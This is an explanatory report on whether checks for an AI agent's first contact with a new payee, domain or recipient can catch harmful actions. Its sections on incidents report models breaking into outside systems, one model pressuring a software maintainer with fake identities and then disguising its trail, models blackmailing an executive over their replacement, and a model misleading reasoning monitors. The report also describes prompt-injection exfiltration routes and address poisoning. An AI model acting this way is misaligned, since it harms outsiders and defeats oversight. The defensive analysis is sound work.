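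The difference between 10% and 18% comes from the update rule. The detector added each link to its history after scoring it, so an attack link that scored high the first time looked familiar when the attackers used it again. Lee and colleagues' model had the same problem. Once it had learned from the first day of the simulated attack, it classified most of the later attacks from the same computer as normal. A check for new payees would similarly miss an agent's monthly payments to a thief after the first one.

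### Following the person behind the login

Ho and colleagues took a different approach at Dropbox with Hopper, a system that looks for signs that someone is using another person's access. They had 784 million successful logins between internal machines over 15 months. Most were technical by-products such as print jobs, and removing these left about 3.5 million.

A simple check that alerted on every link absent from recent history would have produced over 24,000 alerts, about 53 a day, though this is only 0.7% of the 3.5 million logins. Many of these links came from employees taking their turn on call, new staff, people back from a long holiday, and people using a service unusual for their job.

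Hopper instead links logins into paths. If someone logs in to a machine and another login leaves that machine within 24 hours, the second may be a continuation of the first. The system traces each path back to the person whose computer started it, and it raises an alert if two things are true:

- Somewhere on the path, the login details change to another person's.
- The path reaches a machine that the person who started it hasn't used in the past 30 days.

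The intruder on Alice's computer would meet both conditions, because he uses Sally's account and reaches a domain controller that Alice never uses. Either condition alone is often harmless, because employees regularly use new machines with their own accounts and administrators switch accounts as part of their work.

Sometimes the logs don't show whether the login details changed. If the intruder had gone on from the file server, and Sally had also logged in there that day, the next login under her name might be hers. Hopper scores how unusual the path is only in these unclear cases. It counts the days in the past month on which the rarest login before the possible switch occurred, the days on which the rarest login from the switch onwards occurred, and the days on which any path connected the first machine to the last. For each count, it works out the share of past paths with a higher count,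 then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three counts would score 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. With a budget of five alerts a day, Hopper raises an alert if the score is at least as high as the 150th highest from the past month.

Ho and colleagues compared Hopper with an earlier detector, SAL, on 13 months of logins. SAL flags rare links that don't fit the usual pattern for that kind of user and machine.

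| Detector | Attacks found, out of 327 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 | 3,560 |
| SAL, set to give about as many false alarms | 156 | 3,556 |
| SAL, set to find as many attacks | 309 | 27,927 |

Hopper raised just under nine false alarms a day, close to the ten alerts a day in the Berkeley spearphishing study. SAL would have raised about 70 a day to find as many attacks. At Dropbox, then, a new destination was much more useful when combined with a change of identity than when combined with a score for how odd the link was.

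Hopper's detection rate is less certain than its false alarm rate, because the false alarms came from real employees, while 326 of the 327 attacks were simulations that the researchers generated. Many of these simulations ended only when the attacker reached a machine that his first victim couldn't access, which is nearly what Hopper looks for. The remaining attack was an exercise by Dropbox's own security testers, whom the researchers told only to move between machines by logging in. Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious path of that day and the 45th of that month, which is a good result, but for only one attack. Dropbox had found no real lateral movement in its network, so Hopper couldn't be tested against a real intruder.

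The simulations are more informative about intruders who try to avoid new links. In 82 of them, the attacker used only links that legitimate users had made before. A check for new links would have missed all 82 if its records went back far enough, but Hopper caught 75 because it checks whether the machine is new to the person who started the path, even if the link is old. Payee checks involve the same choice between using an individual's history and using the organisation's.

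Such careful attacks aren't always possible. The researchers simulated attacks from the computers of 50 randomly chosen employees. From 37 of these, the attacker couldn't reach a high-value server using only established links, though he could from the other 13. Dropbox also limits each employee's access to what the job requires. At a company where everyone can open everything, an intruder may never need to switch accounts or visit an unfamiliar machine, in which case Hopper would miss him.

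### From internal machines to outside domains and agents

The age of the domain can serve as a second signal when a connection leaves the network. Interisle's figures put 10% of new generic domains on blocklists and perhaps 20% as malicious. They count each domain once, much as the Los Alamos percentages count each link once. A new online shop may get a million visits and a phishing page only fifty, so the harmful share of visits to new domains could be far below 10%.

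A domain-age check would also miss a criminal who hacks an established website or puts his page on a popular file-sharing service, as the attacker did in the one successful attack the Berkeley detector missed. A recent registration should therefore add to the suspicion about a first contact, but an old one shouldn't clear it.

Scoring how surprising a first-time connection is should be useful for agents too. A new paper supplier is an expected payee for a bookkeeping agent, while a first payment to a cryptocurrency exchange would be odd. But at Los Alamos, the facts about each machine came from the laboratory's own records. Much of what an agent knows about a new payee comes from the payee, so a thief could make a payment look expected by posing as a paper supplier.

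Hopper's method may carry over better to AI agents. Ho and colleagues had to infer from timing which login had led to which, and wrong inferences contributed to 19% of the false alarms in clear cases and over 49% in unclear ones. The software that runs an agent can instead record whose request started a task and which documents the agent read during it. A check could then look for a new bank account that the user never mentioned and that came from an email the agent had just opened.

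## Measuring the signal on AI agents' own actions

To measure the signal on agents directly, a researcher would need a log of what agents did. For every outward action, it would record whether the action turned out to be harmful and how often the company had dealt with the counterparty before. Four invented lines show the idea:

| Action | Counterparty | Earlier dealings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
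| Pay £840 | Harlow Paper's usual account | 36 | harmless |
| Pay £2,300 | a new cleaning firm | 0 | harmless |
| Pay £6,100 | the account on a forged invoice | 0 | harmful |
| Email staff salaries | the firm that prints the brochures | 14 | harmful |

With enough lines, the likelihood ratio is the share of harmful actions that have a zero in the third column, divided by the share of harmless actions that do.

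The last column, which records whether an action was harmful, is the hard one to fill in. Someone has to judge both flagged and unflagged actions, or the log will omit harm done through familiar counterparties. That reviewer shouldn't see the third column, which shows whether the counterparty was new, because a reviewer who already distrusts new payees will find more harm among them. Fraud also takes months to discover, so the newest entries will show less harm than actually occurred.

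A company that runs agents could build this log from its own records. The studies below each provide part of it, such as harmful actions without harmless ones for comparison, or labelled actions without a history. None of them reports both shares.

### Whom agents have harmed

Most of the detailed accounts come from capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during these exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September 2026.

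The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

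Two milder examples come from Anthropic's experiments in 2025. When Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, it for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In laboratory tests, models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many threatened to expose him.

The table sorts these and other cases from 2025 and 2026 by target.

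| Target | What the agent did | Would a check on first contacts flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar outsider | Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | yes |
| Unfamiliar outsider | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | yes |
| Unfamiliar outsider | An internal Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | yes, thousands of times |
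| Unfamiliar outsider | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | depends on the identity key |
| Unfamiliar outsider | Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a software project | depends on the identity key |
| Unfamiliar outsider | A banking assistant in a simulation picked an attacker as payee, then asked for confirmation | yes |
| Unfamiliar outsider | Claude told its shop's customers to pay into an invented account | only if it reads account numbers in messages |
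| Known outsider | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | probably not, with the company's history |
| Colleague | Models in laboratory tests blackmailed an executive | no |
| User's own systems | Agents deleted live databases by mistake | no |
| User's own systems | Claude Mythos Preview searched for a user's login details | no |

The table is most useful for showing the kinds of harm that a check would miss. A check that reads only the address can't distinguish blackmail of a colleague from any other internal email. OpenAI's models should not have been inside Hugging Face's systems, but a check against OpenAI's history would probably have treated the domain as familiar, because people at AI companies often use the site.

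In both Mythos 5 cases, the model acted through a shared platform that companies writing software connect to every day, so a check on domains would have passed its actions. It used GitHub, where programmers share code, in AISI's test and PyPI, the public registry for Python software, in Anthropic's. In AISI's test, a check on GitHub accounts would have flagged the maintainer as a stranger.

The PyPI upload had no recipient. Anthropic reports that the model had never heard of the security company whose scanner installed its package. The model then used login details from that scanner to get into the company's systems. This was a first contact, but the package was already on 15 machines by then. A check on first contacts could have flagged several of the model's steps before the upload. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried phone-number services, looked for money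 to pay for a number and finally found a free email provider.

In AISI's case, much of the harmful conduct came after the first contact. The model submitted its code, then used fake accounts to pressure the same maintainer, and later edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A check that treated the maintainer as familiar after the first message would have flagged only that message. AISI's security team eventually discovered the agent by noticing data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Tor is a suspicious destination because of what people use it for, whether or not a machine has connected to it before. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions.

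Seven of the eleven rows involve an unfamiliar outsider, but this is weak evidence of how often agents harm strangers. In the capture-the-flag exercises, testers told models to attack something, and the models had difficulty with the intended target or found another route outside. In the blackmail tests, testers gave the models an executive to threaten. The testers had therefore largely determined what kind of target was available in both cases. Disclosure also biases the sample, since a company whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers has to tell the stranger, while one whose agent wipes a test database can restore a backup and say nothing. The table also has no harmless actions, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is missing.

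### Telling the agent that it is dealing with a stranger

A flag could be shown to the agent itself to remind it that it has never dealt with the recipient. Experiments on the AISI case suggest this would be a weak safeguard. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its malicious code. On a long task, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added statements to this summary suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

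Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also included a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

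These models were working on a task that called for an attack, with some of their safeguards switched off. A bookkeeping agent might take a reminder more seriously. Even so, it would be safer to send the flag to software or a person that can stop the action.

The same incidents suggest an advantage of checking destinations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI case, because Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A program that compares an address with a list doesn't read the reasoning, so such claims can't affect its result.

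### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for further incidents produced a record closer to the ideal log. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other internal sources. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

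The four incidents involved seven runs. If the first scan picked out all seven, it flagged 100% of the seriously harmful transcripts and about 1.9% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 52. Even so, only about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts came from a serious incident.

The figure of 52 is not a valid estimate for new counterparties. The scan had no history, so it flagged any outside address, old or new, and presumably some that only appeared in a document. The numerator is also circular. Anthropic was looking for break-ins over the internet, which nearly always leave an outside address in the transcript, so the scan was almost certain to catch all the harm it was designed to find. An agent that sabotaged files on its own machine might never have reached the second stage.

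The search is more informative about base rates, which differ enormously between settings:

| Setting | Runs with serious or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's broad search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's first search of cybersecurity tests | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |

AISI also counted milder actions, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The rate in its tests also depended heavily on the model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

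If the hypothetical check from the beginning had a likelihood ratio of 10 in all these settings, a flagged run at AISI would have had a 47% chance of containing an unsanctioned action. A flagged transcript in Anthropic's broad search would have had a one in seven million chance of belonging to a serious incident.

Sealed tests are a special case because a model that should have no internet access has no legitimate outside counterparties. Any outside connection is therefore a reason to stop the run, and testers don't need a history of past counterparties to judge it.

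### How many ordinary tasks pay a new account

The share of harmless actions that reach a new counterparty, which is the missing denominator, should be easier to find because ordinary work is plentiful. One source is the tasks that researchers write to test agents. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a widely used test suite in which an agent carries out a user's request despite text planted in its data to divert it. It has simulated environments for office work, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking. Its tasks were written when agents were much less capable.

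*AutoDojo* (2026) reproduces the banking requests word for word. Of the first seven, one only asks for the total spending in a month. The other six move money:

| Request | Account that gets the money | New to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill saved as a text file | the one on the bill | depends on earlier bills |
| Adjust the rent after a landlord's notice | the landlord's | no |
| Return part of a friend's payment for dinner | the friend's | depends on whether incoming payments count |
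| Refund a payment from that same account | the friend's | depends on whether incoming payments count |
| Send Spotify the rest of its increased price | Spotify's, from past transactions | no |
| Set up payments for a new iPhone subscription | one that the user supplies | probably |

Between one and four of the six harmless payments, or 17% to 67%, would therefore count as first contacts. Much of the uncertainty comes from the friend, who has sent the user money but may never have received any. A rule that ignores incoming payments would treat the friend as a new payee and flag a refund for dinner. A later request in the same suite clearly involves a new payee. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) records that *AgentDojo*'s user has moved house and wants a standing order for the new landlord, whose account number is in the request.

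A planted instruction to steal money will usually require a new account, while one to change a password involves no payee. The share of planted tasks that require a new account can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of harmless payments that go to new accounts. If that share is 17%, the ratio is at most about 6. If it is 67%, the ratio is at most 1.5, and the check would barely be worth having.

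Those limits are specific to the test suite. *AgentDojo* uses handwritten user tasks that cover a diverse set of situations, so each kind of payment appears about once. Real users repeat payments such as rent. Suppose an agent makes a user's rent and Spotify payments monthly for a year and each of the other four payments once. Of those 28 payments, one to four (4% to 14%) go to new accounts. With the same attacks and the same check, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio is then between 7 and 28.

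The share of attacks in such a suite is even less realistic. The designers paired each of an environment's ordinary tasks with each of its planted ones, so a few requests yield many attacks. In one set of recorded *AgentDojo* runs that researchers used to test detectors, the attack succeeded in 2,294 runs (85%) and the other 392 had no attack. Four fifths of the successful attacks were on a single model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and a newer model might well have refused many of them.

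The banking requests are still useful for finding awkward cases before a check goes live. All six require the agent to look something up, such as an amount or a payee. The first is the only one where the account number clearly comes from a document an outsider could have written. A reviewer who knew where each number came from could approve the subscription and new-landlord payments, because the user typed those numbers, and examine the bill more closely.

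### What detectors of hijacked agents look at

Several research groups have built detectors that try to recognise a hijacked agent from its *trace*, the record of its tool calls. If new counterparties are a good clue, a detector should be able to learn this from examples, but only if the trace shows whether a counterparty is new.

Some detectors concentrate on the sequence of steps. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use normal runs to derive rules about which tools follow which and what must stay consistent during a run. They tested the method on agents for healthcare and corporate procurement, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. In one example of an inconsistency, a clinic's agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. A procurement agent that paid a thief using the usual tools in the usual order would pass the sequence check,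 and would fail the consistency check only if a rule covered the payee's account.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that read the content of tool calls with detectors that don't. The detectors without content received the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number computed from everything the agent passed to the tool. Payments of £840 and £860 to the same account would almost always have different hashes, so the hash can't show that the agent has paid this account before. On tasks that weren't in the training data, the detectors without content had an AUC of about 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised the AUC to about 0.89.

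Zavrak's explanation is that attacks mostly change the contents of tool calls, not the pattern of calls. In one of the examples, an agent reads a file of sensitive data and then sends an email. An office agent may do this twenty times a day, and whether it is theft depends largely on who receives the email.

This is encouraging for checks on recipients, but it isn't evidence about newness. A detector that reads "accounts@harlowpapers" as text may flag the address as odd, but it can't compare it with the slightly different address the company has written to for three years unless someone gives it that history.

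*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited the tests of eleven detectors, including the two above. Its summary mentions an allowlist in Agent-Sentry and checks on the values passed to tools in Praetor, either of which could cover recipients. None of the eleven descriptions mentions a record of past dealings with each counterparty.

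### What happens when attacks are rare

The audit also found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that contained both attacks and normal runs. None of the studies tried a different share. Abbasi and colleagues therefore ran their own tests and worked out what would happen if only 2% of an agent's sessions contained a successful hijack. They used AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 runs generated by a language model, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks.

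They trained several simple detectors and also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set.

| Detector and what it reads | AUC | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of tools used, plus general behaviour | 0.88 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Order of tools used, plus general behaviour | 0.94 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
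| Full text of every step | 0.999 | 76% | at most 0.4% | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.82 | 87% | 31% | 5% |

"General behaviour" includes the number of steps and the length of the text that tools return. The first detector, with an AUC of 0.88, would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. At the invented company's base rate of one in a thousand, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

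The detector that counts tools has a likelihood ratio of about 4, and the one that uses their order has a ratio of about 15. The hypothetical check for new counterparties, at 10, would fall between them even though it uses only one fact. Because the 10 is made up, the comparison shows only how strong a novelty check would have to be to compete.

A detector's precision depends on the kind of harmless work an agent does about as much as on the number of attacks. AgentDrift includes *hard negatives*, which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. The detector that counts tools flagged 12% of the plainly harmless runs but 39% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if all the harmless runs were plainly harmless and 4% if they were all hard negatives. A sales agent's emails to prospects are hard negatives for a check on first contacts.

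The near-perfect result for full text came from quirks in how the data was made. The string "2026" appears in 74% of the plainly harmless training runs in AgentDrift but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. In the recorded AgentDojo runs, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A detector can pick up such quirks without learning anything about hijacked agents. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, none did better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

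AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on either collection, reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of the hijacked runs there and flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 23. On AgentDrift, the same monitor and model had a ratio of just under 3. The AgentDojo figure may be inflated because Meta, which published the monitor, had evaluated it on that collection. Even so, the gap shows that a check's likelihood ratio can vary widely between settings.

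AlignmentCheck receives the user's request, the tool's name and the arguments, including any recipient, and checks whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks an agent to pay Harlow's invoice and the invoice is forged, paying the thief seems to serve the user's goal, so the monitor may well allow it. A payment history would show that the account is a new payee. Each check could therefore catch harmful actions that the other misses, though Abbasi and colleagues didn't test a version with a payment history.

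### What happens when tools are new

In their other experiment, Abbasi and colleagues tested a different kind of novelty, tools that weren't in a detector's training data. Detectors will meet such tools because companies keep giving agents new ones. The experiment simulated this by hiding a growing share of the tool names from detectors that were already trained.

| Detector | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | False alarm rate, all known | False alarm rate, none known |
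|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of tools | 0.88 | 0.79 | 19% | 66% |
| Order of tools | 0.94 | 0.67 | 4.5% | 74% |
| General behaviour only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 28% |

The best of the three detectors became the worst. When about half the tool calls involved unknown tools, a detector that counted tool names did no better than one that ignored them.

The reason matters for training a detector on counterparties. The detector that reads the order of tools has a placeholder for any tool it doesn't recognise, but the placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the detector never learned how to score it. In use, the placeholder happened to push the score towards "attack", so unfamiliar tools caused false alarms. The researchers largely fixed this by replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training. The false alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools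 were unknown.

A marker for unknown payees could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company trains a detector on the logs of a bookkeeping agent with forty fixed suppliers, and adds simulated thefts that supply the only unknown payees in the data. The detector will learn to treat any unknown payee as a sign of theft. It will score well on the company's own test, but it will also flag a legitimate payment to a new cleaning firm. The training data should therefore include harmless payments to new payees, in roughly the proportion that the agent will encounter at work.

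Some clues are also much easier for an attacker to change than others. Two of the trained detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and in a prompt injection the attacker writes part of that text. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction in AgentDrift, the detector based on tool counts went from catching 77% of attacks to 3%, and the one based on tool order caught none. They didn't check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled an agent. Padding a message is easy, but to make a payee look familiar, an attacker needs an account that the company has already paid, or a way to add their own to its list of payees.

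All these detectors score a session after it has finished. That may be soon enough to find and repair a compromised agent, but the payment has already been sent. A check on the payee needs only the account number and the history, both of which are available before the agent pays.

AgentDrift could support a first, rough measurement. Every run includes the imaginary user's contacts and a label for whether an attack took place. For the email and banking runs, a researcher could calculate the share of hijacked runs in which the recipient is missing from the contacts, then divide it by the same share for harmless runs. The model that wrote the data might have given attackers conspicuous addresses and ordinary users complete contact lists, so a high ratio would be weak evidence until someone found the same pattern in a real company's logs.

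## Testing the check against prompt injection

An attacker can word a planted instruction in endless ways, and a detector that reads the text has to recognise each of them. A check on first contacts ignores the wording and looks at where the money or data is going. The case for relying on it has four steps:

1. The attacker wants money or data.
2. The money or data has to reach an account, address or server that the attacker controls.
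3. The user has never dealt with that destination.
4. The check sees the destination before the agent acts.

If all four hold, the check flags the theft however persuasive the planted text is. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simple case. In the experiment, an agent summarised a web page that contained an instruction to send a secret to an outside server. With no defence, the agent leaked the secret in all 30 runs. A firm order to ignore commands in web content reduced this to 20 runs, and marking the content as untrusted made no difference. A list of four permitted domains stopped every leak, even though the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs.

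The test conditions were close to ideal for the list. The researchers used one small model and an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the list. They didn't measure how often the list would block a site that a user needed, and they warn that real attackers can go through hacked legitimate sites or have a trusted site forward the traffic.

### OpenAI's check on exact web addresses

Opening a web page also sends information, because the site receives the full address and usually records it. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent open an address that contains private data, such as the title of a document. The user may not notice, since agents load images and previews in the background. OpenAI published its defence against this attack on 28 January 2026.

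OpenAI judged that letting an agent open only well-known sites would be an insufficient defence, for two reasons. Many legitimate sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first domain can miss the real destination. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI's system checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It uses a crawler, a program that collects public web pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that address. If it has, the agent opens the address. If not, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from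 the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

The check is a good test of whether an address contains someone's secrets, because the crawler is independent of the user. If planted text makes an agent build an address that ends in the user's phone number, the crawler is very unlikely to have seen that address before. The check is a poor test of whether a site is honest. An attacker's website may well be in the index, which would let the agent open its published pages, while an article that a respected newspaper put online a minute ago may trigger a warning.

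OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data through the web addresses it fetches. The company says a page may still be untrustworthy and may contain harmful instructions or attempts to manipulate the user. The check doesn't cover payments or emails.

Even within this narrow guarantee, some information can get out. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger points out that an agent's choice of which indexed page to open can itself carry information. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. The amount per visit is small:

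information from one visit ≤ log₂(number of pages to choose from) bits

A choice among 32 pages reveals at most five bits, or the answers to five yes-or-no questions. Repeated visits reveal more, so Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. He considers the check a significant improvement but worries that developers won't apply it everywhere, since an earlier protection was missing from OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps. As he understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address the user types as safe for that session, which would include one that a fraudster had persuaded the user to paste in.

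OpenAI has since added a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker (Willison, 2026). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

Anthropic's Claude has a similar rule. Its tool for opening web pages accepts only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Until July 2026, it also accepted links on pages it had already opened, which let an attacker's page supply addresses. Willison reports that a researcher used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and that Anthropic has since removed it.

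### Familiar places that an attacker can use

The argument's third step holds only if the attacker's destination is unfamiliar, but an attacker can open an account on a platform that the victim already uses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an incident in which an approved domain let an agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything an agent can do there. Some lists of approved domains are also risky by default. In November 2025, Willison reported that the default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a service where anyone can record incoming requests.

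In both cases the domain was too broad an identity key, and a check on accounts could have told the attacker's from the user's.

Redirects cause a different error, because the check examines a familiar address but the agent ends up at an unfamiliar one. Checking every redirect address before the agent follows it fixes this. It doesn't help if criminals have hacked the familiar site itself, because the data then goes to a familiar address.

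A familiar destination can also change owners. Salesforce kept a list of sites from which its pages could load images. In September 2025, Willison described how security researchers found an expired domain on the list, registered it, and showed that Salesforce's agent could be made to leak sales contacts to their server. A rule that treats a re-registered domain as new would have caught this. A change of owner is harder to detect with a supplier, because a fraudster who buys a small firm together with its bank account can keep the same name, email address and account number.

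These incidents show that the third step can fail in real products, but not how often. Most come from researchers looking for weaknesses, and nobody has published a count of attacks on agents that separates familiar destinations from new ones.

### Manufactured familiarity

The best measurements of attackers who make themselves look familiar come from cryptocurrency. Blockchains such as Ethereum are public records of payments, and their account addresses are 40-character strings that are hard to remember. Users often copy an address from their recent payments, and many wallet apps have shown only its first and last few characters. An attacker can generate an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim has paid, then plant it in the victim's payment history.

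Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, searched two blockchains for this attack between July 2022 and June 2024.

| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Planted transfers | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Addresses targeted | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Victims who paid a lookalike | 1,502 | 4,004 |
| Payments to lookalikes | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Money lost | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |

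On Ethereum, about 0.01% of planted transfers led to a payment, and about one in 890 targeted addresses lost money. Attackers could afford such a low success rate because a planted transfer cost them about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain. One group spent $2.7 million and collected $29 million.

A payment history that counted every outgoing transfer would have listed most of the lookalike addresses as accounts the victim had paid before, even if it ignored incoming payments. Nearly all the transfers that attackers used to plant these addresses appeared to come from the victim. In 55% of cases, the attacker recorded a transfer of zero, which the software behind many tokens (units of value on a blockchain) allows anyone to do in someone else's name. In 44%, the attacker used a counterfeit token he had created. About 1.5% of the planted transfers were tiny payments from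 the lookalike address to the victim.

A stricter update rule, under which a payee becomes familiar only after the user has approved a payment of real money to it, would have excluded all of these planted transfers. Each victim's first real payment to a lookalike would then have raised a flag. Protecting the history from tampering wouldn't have been enough, because the attackers didn't alter any records but added entries that the blockchain's rules allowed.

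The losses in the table are a minimum, because the search covered only a few tokens tied to the dollar. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers many more currencies from November 2022 to May 2025, and reports 4,209 payments by victims on Ethereum alone, worth about $166 million. One payment of about $70 million accounts for over 40% of that. In May 2024 its sender made a small transfer to the correct address, possibly as a test, and this may have shown the attacker which address to imitate. A lookalike address then appeared in the sender's history, and about an hour later the sender made the large payment to it. The thief later returned the money, according to a news report that Tsuchiya and colleagues cite.

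These studies looked at human victims and didn't test agents. An agent that compares all 40 characters shouldn't mistake a lookalike for the real address. But if a user tells it to pay "the same address as last time", it may take the latest entry, which an attacker may have planted minutes earlier.

Resemblance gives a check a much stronger signal here than newness does. Tsuchiya and colleagues count two addresses as lookalikes if at least the first three and last four characters match. Each character has 16 possible values, so the chance that two unrelated addresses match this closely is

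1 / 16⁷ ≈ 1 in 268 million

Even for a user with 1,000 known addresses, only about one in 268,000 unrelated new addresses would resemble any of them, so a warning about new addresses that resemble known ones would almost never be a false alarm. Lookalike company names and web domains are harder to judge, because people choose them and legitimate ones can be similar.

Attackers can also become familiar by doing honest business first. A fake supplier could deliver £20 worth of printer paper, get paid, and send a false bill for £9,000 the next month. The payment history would be accurate, and several small purchases would make the supplier look even safer. The number of past payments is therefore weak protection unless the check also considers the amount now at stake.

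An attacker can fool the check even more easily if they can write to the history it uses. Anthropic warns that planted text can end up in an agent's memory or in files that the agent reloads every time it starts. A single false sentence there could fool an agent that relies on its own notes to decide whom it has paid before. The check should use records that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's payment records or the mail server's log.

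### Harm that the check doesn't see

The fourth step assumes that the agent's own action reaches the attacker, so the check can examine it. In May 2026, Willison described a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without asking. The user is a familiar recipient, but opening such a message could load images from an outside server and pass data to an attacker. The user's mail display made the first outside contact, after the check on the agent had finished.

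A person can also carry out the injected instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a document with a hidden instruction to forward a file to an outside address. If the agent repeats the instruction in its summary, the reader may take it for a genuine request and send the file himself. A check on the agent's actions would miss this because the agent has contacted nobody. An ordinary email filter that covers people as well as agents might still flag the new recipient.

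Blocking outside images in messages that agents write would close the first of these gaps. No check on destinations can help when an attacker only wants to cause damage, as with the planted instructions to sell a user's shares or delete an audit message. The first step of the argument, that something has to reach the attacker, is false in those cases.

### Turning the check against its reviewers

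An attacker who can't avoid a flag may be able to hide it among harmless ones. The invented company's check raises about 37 flags every working day. Suppose its reviewers can examine 40 properly, and planted text makes the agent request price lists from 100 harmless new firms before it sends the customer list to the attacker. The day's total rises to about 138 flags, and reviewers who pick 40 at random have about a 29% chance of examining the theft. They may also examine each flag less carefully, given that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its permission prompts.

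A limit on new contacts per task would make this harder, and a sudden burst of them is itself suspicious. Grouping flags by the document that led to them would also help. Reviewers would then see one suspicious web page with 101 new contacts and could deal with all of them in one decision.

The attacker can also supply an excuse for the new account. Forged invoices usually include one, such as the supplier having changed banks. If a reviewer asks the agent why it wants to pay a new account, it may answer that the supplier has sent updated details. This accurately summarizes the forged invoice but sounds like independent confirmation. Reviewers should therefore see the old account number, the new one and the document the new one came from, rather than rely on the agent's description.

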